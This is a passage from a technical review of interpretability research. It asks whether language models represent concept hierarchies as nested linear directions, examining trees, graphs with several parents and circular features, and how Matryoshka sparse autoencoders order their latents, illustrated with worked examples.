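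A hierarchy learned from patterns in text is still part of the model, as are the grammar and facts it learns the same way. The model also uses the unembedding vectors in every prediction. Adding the animal vector to the final activation vector raises the odds of animal words by the same amount, however the vectors came to be arranged. But we cannot tell from the hierarchy's origin whether the model moves its activations along that vector when it processes a sentence about owls.

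A statistical origin would, however, affect what kind of hierarchy the model has. In Park and colleagues' ideal picture, every animal word has the same value along the animal vector. In the seven-word tree, with averages as concept vectors, "animal" has a value of 1.04 and "bird" 0.90, so words closer to the centre of a category belong to it more strongly. The scatter that Park and colleagues found among real words could be random or follow this pattern. Checking whether a word's value falls with its distance from the parent in WordNet would help decide which.

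Co-occurrence and taxonomy also group some words differently. For example, a model that learned only co-occurrence should place "dolphin" closer to fish than WordNet does. Nava and Wyart's theory leaves such cases out, because it averages over all pairs at the same distance and treats deviations from that average as noise. If a model had learned a taxonomy that goes beyond co-occurrence, it would show in where the model places these words.

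Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments on invented properties come closest to testing this. When similarity and taxonomy predicted opposite answers, their intervention usually changed the answer as taxonomy predicted, which would be surprising if the model relied on similarity alone. But they measured similarity between concepts, not co-occurrence.

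## Hierarchical relations in the middle layers and their effect on predictions

Researchers usually train SAEs on activation vectors from a model's middle layers, but Park and colleagues measured right angles between unembedding vectors, which the model uses only at its last step. A hierarchy among unembedding vectors is therefore only weak evidence that the middle layers have the hierarchy a Matryoshka dictionary assumes.

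In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), researchers trained nine models the size of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seed. Through most of the network, the models computed in directions roughly at right angles to the unembedding vectors, and only the last few layers turned the result towards those vectors. If larger models work the same way, "animal" could have one direction in the middle of the network and another at the output.

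Concepts also seem easiest to read and change in the middle layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites studies of sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness in which probes and steering worked best in these layers, for instance at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

Activation vectors are harder to study than unembedding vectors because they change with the sentence. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into others that brought up, for example, its category or sensory properties. Changing the sentence moved each word's vector in a different direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation. A middle-layer vector for "owl" therefore depends on the prompts researchers use to obtain it.

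### A map from child to parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata and colleagues ran the most detailed test of hierarchy in these layers. It covered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five domains: locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. One chain of locations runs from Osaka to Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia.

Only some of these links mean "is a kind of". Osaka is part of Japan, and Babe Ruth is an individual baseball player, not a kind of one. The organisms match the hierarchies in WordNet most closely.

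The researchers kept only links for which the model chose the right parent from a list. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 25,037 of the 27,971 most specific locations but only 1,959 of the 4,464 most specific research topics. The results therefore describe how models represent links they can identify.

The prompt asks for a higher-level label and gives five solved examples, then the child's name and a list of possible parents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took the activation vector at the last token of the child's name in layer 12 of 32, and the average vector over the parent's name in layer 21. They approximated the model's computation between the two with a linear map:

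parent vector ≈ W · (child vector) + b.

The matrix W describes how the parent vector changes when the child vector changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. Each pair of adjacent levels in each domain has its own W and b.

Running the map backwards gives a concept vector for each parent:

v(Japan) ∝ average of W⁺ · (vector for "Japan" − b),

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W. The result is the direction that children of Japan should share in layer 12, if the map is right.

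Accuracy measures whether the parent is decodable. The researchers take the dot product of a new child's vector with every candidate parent's concept vector and choose the highest. Causality measures whether changing the vector changes the prediction. To move Paris from France to Germany, they edit the activation vector at the last token of "Paris" in every layer:

new vector = old vector + β · (length of old vector) · (v(Germany) − v(France)),

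where β sets the strength. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

The researchers tested the maps on branches of each hierarchy that they had not used to estimate them. For locations, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. This test is stricter than that of Park and colleagues, who held out single words.

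### Decoding the parent

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels. "Averaging" uses the mean of a parent's children as the parent's concept vector. "SVM" is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. It had an advantage because it was trained on some of the test data.

| Domain | Accuracy: map | Averaging | SVM | Causality: map | Averaging | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
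| Locations | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The map beat both alternatives in every domain. Its accuracy was highest for organizations, which may be partly due to their names. One of the links runs from "Automotive company" to "Company", where the last token of the child's name is the parent's name. The link from "Eastern Asia" to "Asia" has the same problem. Organism names contain fewer such clues, so the map's accuracy of 0.72 on organisms is more informative. For example, nothing in the name "Artiodactyla" (the even-toed ungulates) indicates "Mammal".

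This is good evidence that middle layers contain information about general concepts, and some evidence for a shared component. A single "Mammal" vector has to fit many different mammals, including ones outside the training data. But it only has to fit them better than "Bird" or "Fish" does, which is possible even if not every mammal's vector contains the same component.

The result is weaker evidence about implication, because the request for a higher-level label comes before the child concept's name. A model with an undivided "owl" representation could retrieve "bird" in response to the request, yet not represent "bird" in a story about an owl. Applying the same concept vectors to names in ordinary sentences would show whether the model represents the parent concept without such a request.

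### Changing the prediction

In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the parent's vector changed the model's preference in 35–67% of cases, depending on the domain. One edit switched the model's preference from baseball to soccer for Hank Aaron, but another failed to switch it from basketball to tennis for LeBron James. Unlike accuracy scores, the successful edits show that at least some of the decodable information affects the output.

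These results don't show that the model has reclassified the child concept. Adding a "Germany" vector in every layer might make the word "Germany" more probable without changing anything else the model predicts about Paris. A harder test would be to ask the model about a consequence of the change, such as which language people in Paris speak.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether models extend an invented property of a category to its members. Their edits worked best at the last token of the member's name, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B, and had little effect at the category's name. The middle layers therefore contain something that controls inheritance, although it mixes taxonomy with similarity.

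Qwen3 14B, the largest model that Sakata and colleagues tested, had low causality. Edits succeeded for only 12% of organisms and 28% of persons, although accuracy in both domains was about 0.8. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that influence this model's predictions may not be linear.

Their own additional results suggest that a low causality score can reflect the prompt or the method, which makes it poor evidence that a model does not use a hierarchy. When they replaced the multiple-choice prompt with simple statements such as "X is a Y", causality rose to 0.47 for organisms and 0.78 for persons. Llama 3.1 8B also improved, from 0.57 to 0.80 for organisms. With both prompts, plain averaging changed Qwen3 14B's answers more often than the map did for locations and organisms. Like the map, averaging produces a single direction for each parent, so effective linear directions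 exist for those domains and the map fails to find the best ones.

Sobotka and colleagues recovered their invented taxonomy from layer 8 of 16 in OLMo 2 1B, and they also found that the prompt can change which hierarchy a model follows. They trained this model and Pythia 1B on one grouping of entities, then gave both models prompts that implied another. As they added examples to the prompt, the models came to extend new properties according to the prompt's grouping. A dictionary's vectors are fixed, so it could represent such a change only by activating different latents.

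### Separate directions for separate domains

Accuracy and causality were highest when the inverse map kept about 150 to 250 directions, in models whose activation vectors have 3,072 to 5,120 entries. Sakata and colleagues conclude that hierarchical information lies in a small subspace, or limited set of directions. The exact number partly reflects the method, because a map estimated from eight examples is noisy and inverting its weaker directions magnifies the noise. But the number is far more than one, so the result is not evidence of a single direction from specific to general.

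The researchers then estimated a map on one domain and tested it on another. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs the edits almost never worked. The directions the maps read from also overlapped less between domains than within them.

Decoding can transfer even when control does not, because a child's vector may carry several traces of its parent, and the later layers may use only some of them. A map estimated on persons might capture enough information to tell Japanese cities from Chinese ones, but not the part that determines the model's answer. Similarly, an SAE latent that is active on every mammal, and whose vector resembles a "mammal" probe, may have little influence on what the model writes about mammals.

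Sakata and colleagues argue that the domains' hierarchies have similar shapes, although they use different directions. They treated each domain's concept vectors as a cloud of points and grew a ball around every point, recording the ball sizes at which clusters merged and loops appeared or closed. The average distance between these records was 1.88 for two hierarchical domains and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and a baseline, such as nouns from film reviews.

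This comparison is flawed because the concept vectors had passed through an inverse map, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the model. That difference could account for some or all of the gap. Applying the same kind of map to the nouns' vectors would provide a fairer control. The maps may also affect the plots in which the concept vectors of one branch, such as Asia, separate by level. Each level has its own map, which could create this separation even if it is absent in the model.

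The cross-domain results fit several separate hierarchies better than one ranking of all concepts. The model may place "Asia" above "Japan" and "athlete" above "golfer", but these experiments don't determine whether "Japan" is more general than "athlete". If a Matryoshka dictionary puts one before the other, that order must come from something other than these hierarchies.

An older result offers some support for a common scale. As *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* recounts, Limisiewicz and Mareček found in 2021 that about twenty dimensions of the language model BERT were enough to predict a word's depth in WordNet and its distance from other words. But depth in WordNet depends on how finely lexicographers divided each subject, so it is an imperfect measure of a word's generality. The result also held only for words in the same sentence.

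### Latents for the relation

A model could represent the relation between two concepts as well as the concepts themselves. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put pairs of words from WordNet into short neutral sentences and trained probes to identify how the words were related. The five options were synonyms, antonyms, a more general word, a more specific word and no relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the best layers reached an accuracy of 0.75 for more general words and 0.84 for more specific ones. The evidence was spread widely around the middle of the network.

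To look for each relation in SAE latents, they then selected the 256 latents out of 32,768 with the most weight in a probe. Adding the latents for "more general" to unrelated pairs increased the share that the probe assigned to this relation by 69 percentage points, and removing them from related pairs changed a correct answer in 35% of cases. For "more specific", the figures were 75 points and 41%. Random latents had less than a tenth of the effect.

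Diera and Scherp conclude that the model encodes the upward relation redundantly and the downward one more compactly. Removing the latents reduced the probe's margin about five times as much for "more specific", but the gap between 35% and 41% is small. The paper also gives conflicting examples of which word comes first in a pair, so it is hard to tell which relation the model encodes more compactly.

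Diera and Scherp measured all these effects on the probe and make no claim about the model's predictions. Their experiment shows that an SAE can retain information about hierarchical relations, spread over many latents, but not that the model uses those latents to make predictions.

### Leping and the dolphin

A nested dictionary should represent an owl as both a bird and an animal. Two of the errors that Sakata and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B show that success at one level of the hierarchy does not guarantee success at the next.

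| Concept | Decoded chain | Correct chain |
|---|---|---|
| Leping, a city | India, Eastern Asia, Asia | China, Eastern Asia, Asia |
| Dolphin | Cetacea, Fish | Cetacea, Mammal |

The first chain does not fit into any single tree of places, because India is not in Eastern Asia. In the second chain, the specific category is right but the general one is wrong.

The method allows such chains because each map links a concept only to its immediate parent. The step to "Eastern Asia" therefore presumably starts from the vector for "China", not "Leping". The second error would mean that the vector for "Cetacea", the group of whales and dolphins, fits "Fish" better than "Mammal". If each step does start from the parent's vector, even a fully correct chain would not show that the dolphin's own vector contains "mammal".

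The average scores also make whole chains look more reliable than they are. If each of the two steps for an organism had an accuracy of 0.72 and their errors were independent, only about 52% of the chains would be entirely correct.

In 2022, Lin and Ng tested BERT for links that skip a level of the hierarchy, according to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. When their probe correctly recognized both "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal", it also recognized "an owl is an animal" about 80% of the time. But the probe's training data included such longer links, so it could have learned them without combining the shorter ones. A better test for nested dictionaries would decode all of a concept's ancestors from its vector, then remove "bird" from the owl vector and check whether "animal" can still be decoded.

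The dolphin error is consistent with the model having learned which words occur together, but it could also mean that the model groups dolphins and fish under "sea animal". The data are not enough to tell which, because each concept in them has exactly one parent and "sea animal" is not a possible answer.

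## Concepts whose relations do not form a tree

Many concepts, like "dolphin", have more than one parent. Every queen is both female and royal, but most females are not royal and many royals are not female. So "queen" falls under two general concepts, neither of which falls under the other.

### What a one-parent scheme does to "queen"

In a tree, where no concept has more than one parent, two concepts can overlap only if one contains the other. A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, allows several parents but no loops, so "dolphin" can fall under both "mammal" and "sea animal". In a DAG, cross-classification arises when two independent divisions apply to the same things. For example, sex divides people into female and male, rank divides them into royals and commoners, and all four combinations occur.

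A scheme that allows each concept only one parent must either drop a link or duplicate concepts. If "queen" goes under "royalty", someone who follows the links down from "female" will never reach it. To keep both links, the scheme can divide royals into female and male, but it then has to divide commoners the same way, and "female" appears twice. A tree that divides people by sex, then rank, then age, with two options each time, needs 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 concepts below the top, while three separate divisions need only 6. With ten such traits, the tree needs 2,046 concepts and the separate divisions need 20.

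When a concept has two parents and a hierarchy keeps only one, the omission is hard to notice because measurements that use the remaining parent can still succeed. Suppose the female vector is (3, 0), the royalty vector is (0, 4), and "queen" is their sum, (3, 4). If "royalty" is the only parent, the refinement is "queen" minus "royalty", or (3, 0). This is at right angles to the royalty vector, as hierarchical orthogonality requires, but it is also the missing parent, "female". The test would also succeed with "female" as the only parent, so a right angle between parent and refinement is no evidence that a concept has only one parent.

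If vectors add up in this way, "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" should form a parallelogram. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched for such shapes in Gemma 2 2B and found mostly noise among the vectors of SAE latents. The shapes were also poor in the model's early activation vectors, partly because directions unrelated to meaning, such as word length, distorted them ("Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria"). After the researchers removed such directions, the difference vectors for each relation, such as country to capital, clustered tightly. But their method favors directions in which pairs with the same relation agree, so it would produce some of this tightening anyway.

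### How the test data became trees

Much of the evidence for hierarchy in models comes from data that researchers had already made tree-shaped. WordNet is a directed acyclic graph, so a concept can have more than one parent. When Nava and Wyart reduced it to a tree, they broke ties between equally deep parents alphabetically. They also removed ambiguous words, which reduced 17,566 candidate words to 11,735 word-meaning pairs.

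When Bussmann and colleagues linked latents across SAEs of different sizes, the links often formed a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree. To make their diagrams readable, they drew each latent only under its most similar parent. One experiment in *Feature Hedging* (2025) trains small Matryoshka SAEs on tree-shaped artificial data, with one parent feature and three children that can appear only when the parent does.

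| Study | Starting point | Step that produced a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | WordNet | Used one parent to compute each refinement |
| Nava and Wyart | WordNet nouns | Kept the deepest parent and removed ambiguous words |
| Sakata and colleagues | Five domains, including places and organisms | Gave every item one parent, and arranged organisms by Linnaean taxonomy |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Links between latents | Drew only the link to the most similar parent |
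| *Feature Hedging* | Artificial vectors | Generated one parent with three children |

Such studies can show that the links in the tree hold, for example that a model's vector for an owl contains information about birds, but they never test the links they removed, so they cannot show that a tree is the right shape.

Scoring can hide second parents as well. Sakata and colleagues accept only the parent with the highest score, so a second correct parent would count as an error if it scored highest. For the research topic "Information Retrieval and Search Behavior", the decoded chain ran through information systems and computer science to "Social Sciences", but the correct answer was "Physical Sciences". The study of how people search belongs partly to the social sciences. But the last step presumably starts from the vector for "Computer Science", so the topic may not explain the error. Comparing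 all the candidates' scores would show whether "Physical Sciences" was a close second.

At least one finding does not depend on pruning WordNet to a tree. Nava and Wyart also measured distances in the original graph, where a concept can have several parents, and co-occurrence again fell with distance. But their theorems about which distinctions come first require a tree.

### Lattices of attributes

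Formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for organizing things by their attributes, allows a concept to have several parents. It defines a concept as a set of things together with all the attributes they share, where no other thing has all of those attributes. Suppose owls and penguins have feathers, and penguins and trout live in the sea. The concept with both attributes covers only penguins and falls under both "feathered" and "sea-living". Concepts defined this way form a lattice, in which any two have a most general concept below them, their meet, and a most specific concept above them, their join.

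*From Tokens to Lattices* (2025) builds lattices from masked language models, which fill in missing words. Its method inserts objects and attributes into sentence templates and uses the model's probabilities to decide which objects have which attributes. The lattices show what a model has learned about the attributes, but not how its vectors are arranged.

Xiong worked directly with the vectors, using a threshold along each attribute's direction to decide whether each word has that attribute. For animals in Llama 3.1 8B, these decisions had an F1 score of 82.5, compared with 45.3 for random directions. Xiong also proved that the resulting table of attributes always yields a lattice. But the proof applies to any table of yes-or-no entries, including one made with random directions, so finding a lattice is not evidence about the model.

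A more informative test checked whether the meets and joins were correct. Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts from each of five parts of WordNet, each pair with a common descendant and a common ancestor. The method ranked the correct answers higher than both a method based on averages and a random method did.

This is weak evidence for multiple parents. The selection rule allows pairs such as "animal" and "bird", which share descendants even in a tree. The formula for meets is also questionable, because it takes the weaker of the two concepts' values for each attribute. A penguin has a bird's feathers and a sea animal's habitat, so the stronger value would make more sense. In Xiong's examples, the top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include pony, mustang and thoroughbred, which are not zebras.

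### Latents with several parents

The most direct test on SAE latents comes from Shen and colleagues, who designed an SAE that can assign each latent no parent, one parent or several. It compares whole sets of possible parents instead of adding links one at a time. To be accepted, a set must meet three conditions:

- All the parents are active together on enough of the child's tokens.
- The sum of the parents' contributions matches the child's contribution better than that of any competing set.
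- Adding the child improves the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve alone.

The match in the second condition is

fit = 1 − (average of |c − p|²) / (average of |c|²),

where c is the child latent's strength times its dictionary vector, p is the sum of the same products for the parents, and the averages cover the tokens on which the child is active.

The researchers first used artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child feature could appear only when all its parents did. In the table, a dash means the SAE has no parent links of its own.

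| SAE | Features recovered | Correct, no parent | Correct, one parent | Correct, two parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Luo and colleagues' tree | 23 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary SAE | 24 | – | – | – |

The tree designs allow only one parent, so their zeros for two parents are unavoidable. But both trees also missed six of the eight features with a single parent. The ordinary SAE recovered every feature, so a dictionary can contain the right features without recording how they are related.

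Shen and colleagues then trained their SAE on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. After training, 5,421 of the 30,720 latents had one parent and 1,670 had several, so 23.6% of the latents with parents had more than one. About 65% of all latents had neither parents nor children. Before the links began to influence training, 2,343 latents had one parent and 782 had several, so the share with more than one was 25.0%. The number of latents with parents more than doubled after that point, but the share with several hardly changed, which suggests that this part of the training did not create the pattern of multiple parents. The share could still depend on the original dictionary and on the acceptance thresholds.

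One latent with three parents is active on references to appellants, the people who bring an appeal. Its parents are active on appellate expressions, on forms of "appeal" and "appellant", and on terms for the parties to a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 442 of the child's 484 tokens (91%). The child was active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active, but on at most 38% of any single parent's tokens. The fit was 0.55 with all three parents, 0.45 with the best two and 0.25 with the best one.

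On these figures, "appellant" is close to being the combination of its parents, much as "queen" combines "female" and "royalty". The model may represent it that way, but sparsity encourages an SAE to merge features that often appear together, as in the "red triangle" example, and a merged latent would look similar. Adding the child reduced the reconstruction error by only 6% of what it was with no latents, so the child contributes a little beyond its parents, but not enough to rule out a merger. Shen and colleagues also chose this case because its vocabulary is easy to interpret.

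As a broader check, the researchers asked a language model whether each link made sense, without telling it which method had produced the link. The model accepted 75% of the sets with several parents and 77% of the single parents, compared with 35% and 30% for a Matryoshka SAE with links based on masked cosine similarity. Extra parents are easy to find by chance. When the researchers chose links one at a time in a fixed dictionary, only 35% of the sets with several parents reliably predicted activity on new data, compared with 66% when they chose whole sets. The DAGs that Bussmann and colleagues found may therefore contain many false links.

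There is little direct evidence on whether context changes a concept's parents. Sakata and colleagues leave the role of context to future work, as do Nava and Wyart. On the 42 appellant tokens where at least one parent was inactive, the context may have made that parent irrelevant, or the SAE may have missed it. The closest evidence is Sobotka and colleagues' experiment, in which a prompt changed how models grouped invented entities.

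### Circles the model computes with

Some relations fit neither a tree nor a DAG. "Monday" and "Thursday" both fall under "day of the week", but that link does not capture the order of the days or the fact that Sunday is next to Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if it splits neither into independent parts nor into parts that never occur together. A feature for place, for example, could split into latitude and longitude as independent parts, and a feature for dog breed could split into individual breeds that never occur together.

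The researchers grouped SAE latents with similar vectors, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, the days and months also formed circles.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by asking them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. They trained a probe to read the position on the circle from the activation vector at the word "Monday". They then moved that position to another day and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions, so that only the position on the circle still carried information about the day.

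In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When the researchers tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle. These results are strong evidence that the models compute with the circle, at least in these tasks. GPT-2 small also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days, so having a circle does not mean a model can use it for this kind of arithmetic.

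The circle also has positions between the days, which a set of seven separate child concepts lacks. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday.

It is unclear how common these shapes are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 small and found few others that they could interpret. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that circles may be only the easiest cases to notice, because they fit in two dimensions and researchers already knew to look for them. According to the post, it is also hard to see how arranging features in a tree could explain a circle.

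### Places, traits and topics

Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies that found directions in language models for latitude, longitude and years of birth and death. Places that are close on a map can be far apart in a tree. For example, the smallest region in the tree that contains two neighboring towns on opposite sides of the French–German border is Western Europe. A model can represent both coordinates and countries, but in their tests on places, Sakata and colleagues looked only for the tree.

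Traits such as soft or hard vary by degree and have no obvious place in a hierarchy. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, estimated directions for 32 pairs of opposites, including soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They compared the positions of 360 words along these directions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8.

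The directions overlap, although none of the traits contains another. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the directions in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if all 32 had been at right angles. The overlap also affects what the models write. Moving the vector for "piano" towards "beautiful" makes a model more likely to call a piano soft, and such side effects were larger for pairs of traits with more similar directions. Even if the three dimensions were treated as general concepts above the 32 traits, a trait could fall under all three at once, to different degrees.

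Latents also form groups based on the text in which they are active. Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by how often they were active within the same 256 tokens. With two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text. With three, the English group split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Latents in the same group also tended to have similar vectors, far more than would be expected by chance.

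The method groups latents by the kind of document they are active in, not the kind of thing they represent, although the result looks like a coarse-to-fine hierarchy. A latent for owls might be active in both dialogue and scientific papers, but the method would still assign it to one group. In a similar example from the Apollo Research post, a sentence about blue boats is close both to sentences about blue things and to sentences about boats.

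### What a nested order can accommodate

A Matryoshka dictionary can represent "queen" the way it would represent "red square", with early "female" and "royalty" latents active alongside a later "queen" latent. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) builds a much larger DAG from 50 animal classes and 85 attributes, with 64,315 concepts on 26 levels. A dictionary would not need a latent for each concept, because it could represent the combinations by activating latents for the 85 attributes together.

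This is a good answer in principle to the objection about multiple parents, but it has been harder to put into practice. In Shen and colleagues' artificial data, the Matryoshka SAE recovered only 19 of the 24 features, while the ordinary SAE recovered them all. The total does not show whether features with two parents caused the loss, but repeating the test with only single-parent features would help to find out.

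A circle is a different problem, because none of its positions is more general than the others. Suppose an early latent points towards Sunday and is active on every day whose vector has a positive dot product with its own. The days are about 51 degrees apart, so the cosine with Sunday is 0.62 for Saturday and Monday and −0.22 for Friday and Tuesday. The latent is therefore active on Saturday, Sunday and Monday. A later "Monday" latent would have perfect activation coverage with the early latent and look like its child. If the early latent had pointed towards Wednesday, it would have been active on Tuesday to Thursday, and "Monday" would have had no such parent.

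Continuous quantities raise the same difficulty, since a latent for a wide range of latitudes can look like the parent of one for a narrower range inside it. A trait such as softness may not even have a wide and a narrow version to compare. A Matryoshka dictionary still has to put the latent for "soft" in one of its groups, although the meaning of "soft" doesn't determine whether it should come before or after "owl".

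## What decides a latent's place in a Matryoshka dictionary

Training a Matryoshka SAE sorts latents by how much they help to rebuild activation vectors. Nothing in the training refers to meaning, so the meanings of "soft" and "owl" don't directly determine which comes first. General concepts often help a lot, but so does anything that is common or strong.

### The loss

For an activation vector x and dictionary sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the sum of errors that training minimizes, averaged over tokens, is

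loss = Σₘ |x − (b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ)|²,

where the sum runs over the n sizes, and b, f and d are the offset, strengths and vectors, as in an ordinary SAE. Bussmann and colleagues add a further term to keep latents from staying permanently inactive. The SAE computes each strength only once, so a latent has the same strength in every reconstruction that includes it.

The effect on the order is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose the dictionary vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, and the full dictionary rebuilds x exactly. An active latent then removes the square of its strength from the error of every reconstruction that includes it. On average, latent i removes

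wᵢ = (share of tokens on which it is active) × (its average squared strength on those tokens),

and the loss becomes

loss = constant − Σᵢ kᵢwᵢ,

where kᵢ is the number of reconstructions that include latent i. With five dictionary sizes, k is 5 for latents in the first group and 1 for those in the last. The loss is lowest when the latents with the largest w also have the largest k, so the first group should contain the latents that remove the most squared error.

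Doubling a latent's frequency doubles w, and doubling its strength quadruples w. Neither frequency nor strength measures generality, although frequency is related to it within a family of concepts. If the model represents "animal" whenever it represents "dog", the animal direction is present on at least as many tokens as the dog refinement. If both have the same strength, "animal" therefore removes at least as much error as the refinement. This partly supports the expectation that general concepts come first, but the order also depends on the concepts' strengths.

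### One place for an animal and a dog

Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for only one latent. The animal direction is present on 1% of all tokens, with strength 2. The animal is a dog on 0.4% of all tokens, and only those tokens also contain the dog refinement, with strength 4. The two directions have length one and are at right angles. For simplicity, the other animals have no refinements, nothing else is present on these tokens, and the offset is zero.

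A latent along the animal direction removes 0.01 × 2² = 0.040 of squared error, and one along the dog refinement removes 0.004 × 4² = 0.064. The dog latent removes more error, although the refinement is present on fewer than half as many tokens as the animal direction.

A mixture of the two does better still. If the latent's vector has weight a on "animal" and r on the refinement, with a² + r² = 1, it removes

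0.006 × (2a)² + 0.004 × (2a + 4r)².

The first part comes from the other animals and the second from dogs. The sum is largest, at 0.086, when a is about 0.57 and r is about 0.82. The best single latent is therefore a mix of "animal" and the dog refinement, weighted towards the refinement.

The result changes if no child dominates. Suppose dogs, cats, horses and birds each account for 0.25% of tokens, and each has its own refinement of strength 4, at right angles to the others. The same calculation then gives a mixture with more of the parent than of any single child.

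| | Dogs dominate | Four equally common animals |
|---|---|---|
| Error removed by "animal" alone | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Error removed by one refinement alone | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Error removed by the best mixture | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| Weight of "animal" in the mixture | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Weight of each refinement in the mixture | 0.82 | 0.35 |

With four equal children, the mixture points in the direction of the average animal vector. It is equally strong on all four kinds, so anyone reading the text that activates it would reasonably label it "animal". But its vector also contains some of the dog, cat, horse and bird refinements, which later latents have to correct for. The dog latent would need a weight of 0.87 on the dog refinement and −0.29 on each of the other three. It would be at right angles to the early latent because it supplies what remains after the best single vector is fitted. A right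 angle like this in a trained dictionary is therefore weak evidence of hierarchical orthogonality in the model.

When dogs dominate, the early latent is harder to label. It activates at 1.14 on other animals and 4.43 on dogs, so the text that activates it most would all be about dogs. The SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B also apply a single threshold to all latents after training and set weaker activations to zero. With a threshold between 1.14 and 4.43, this latent would be active only on dogs.

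Adding a second latent would not restore the expected order. If the early latent keeps its mixed vector, most of the remaining error is on tokens about other animals. The best second latent has a weight of 0.82 on "animal" and −0.57 on the dog refinement, so it is active on other animals and inactive on dogs. The errors of the one-latent and two-latent reconstructions add up to 0.019, compared with 0.064 for a dictionary with a pure "animal" latent followed by the dog refinement. In this example, the Matryoshka loss is clearly lower for the wrong hierarchy, even though the activation vectors contain the right one.

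### How often the order should follow generality

A general rule follows from the same figures. If a child is present on a share q of its parent's tokens, and its refinement is t times as strong as the parent, the refinement removes more error than the parent when

q × t² > 1.

A child that accounts for 40% of its parent's tokens needs a refinement about 1.6 times as strong as the parent, while a child that accounts for 10% needs one about 3.2 times as strong. The order should therefore follow generality when a parent has several children of similar frequency, but may not follow it when one child is both very common and strongly represented.

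Shang and colleagues' measurements suggest that such failures are uncommon. In the models they studied, the parent's vector and the refinement contributed about equally to the length of the child's vector, which makes t close to 1. But this result is an average over many concepts, and it describes each concept's average vector, not strengths on individual tokens, so some families could still have a child that meets the condition.

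Nava and Wyart show that broad contrasts account for more of the spread among word vectors than fine ones, which also suggests that general distinctions should come first. Applying this to SAEs goes beyond their theorem, which counts each word once and assumes that similarity depends only on distance in the tree. SAE training counts every token, so "dog" has far more influence than "ocelot", and a balanced tree of words can become very unbalanced. SAEs are also trained on activation vectors, which carry much besides the current word.

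### Frequent concepts and general ones

Comparisons between unrelated concepts are a bigger problem because, without a parent-child relation, the more general concept need not be the more frequent one. Suppose a comma direction is present on 4% of tokens with strength 2. It removes 0.16 of squared error, four times as much as "animal" does in the example, so it belongs in an earlier group even though "animal" has far more kinds beneath it.

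The usual tests of Matryoshka SAEs do not distinguish the two properties either. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues found that a Matryoshka SAE needed one latent on average to capture which words start with a given letter, while a standard SAE split this information among three. Spelling features are not parent concepts, so the result shows only that nesting protects features that apply to many tokens from being split, whether or not they are general in meaning.

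*Feature Hedging* uses "general" in yet another way. It treats parts of speech as very general concepts that the earliest levels should learn, so it tests SAEs on them. Parts of speech divide up nearly all text, so latents for them should remove a lot of error. But "noun" describes the word "owl", not the bird, so it is not part of the chain from owl to animal.

### What the groups of trained dictionaries contain

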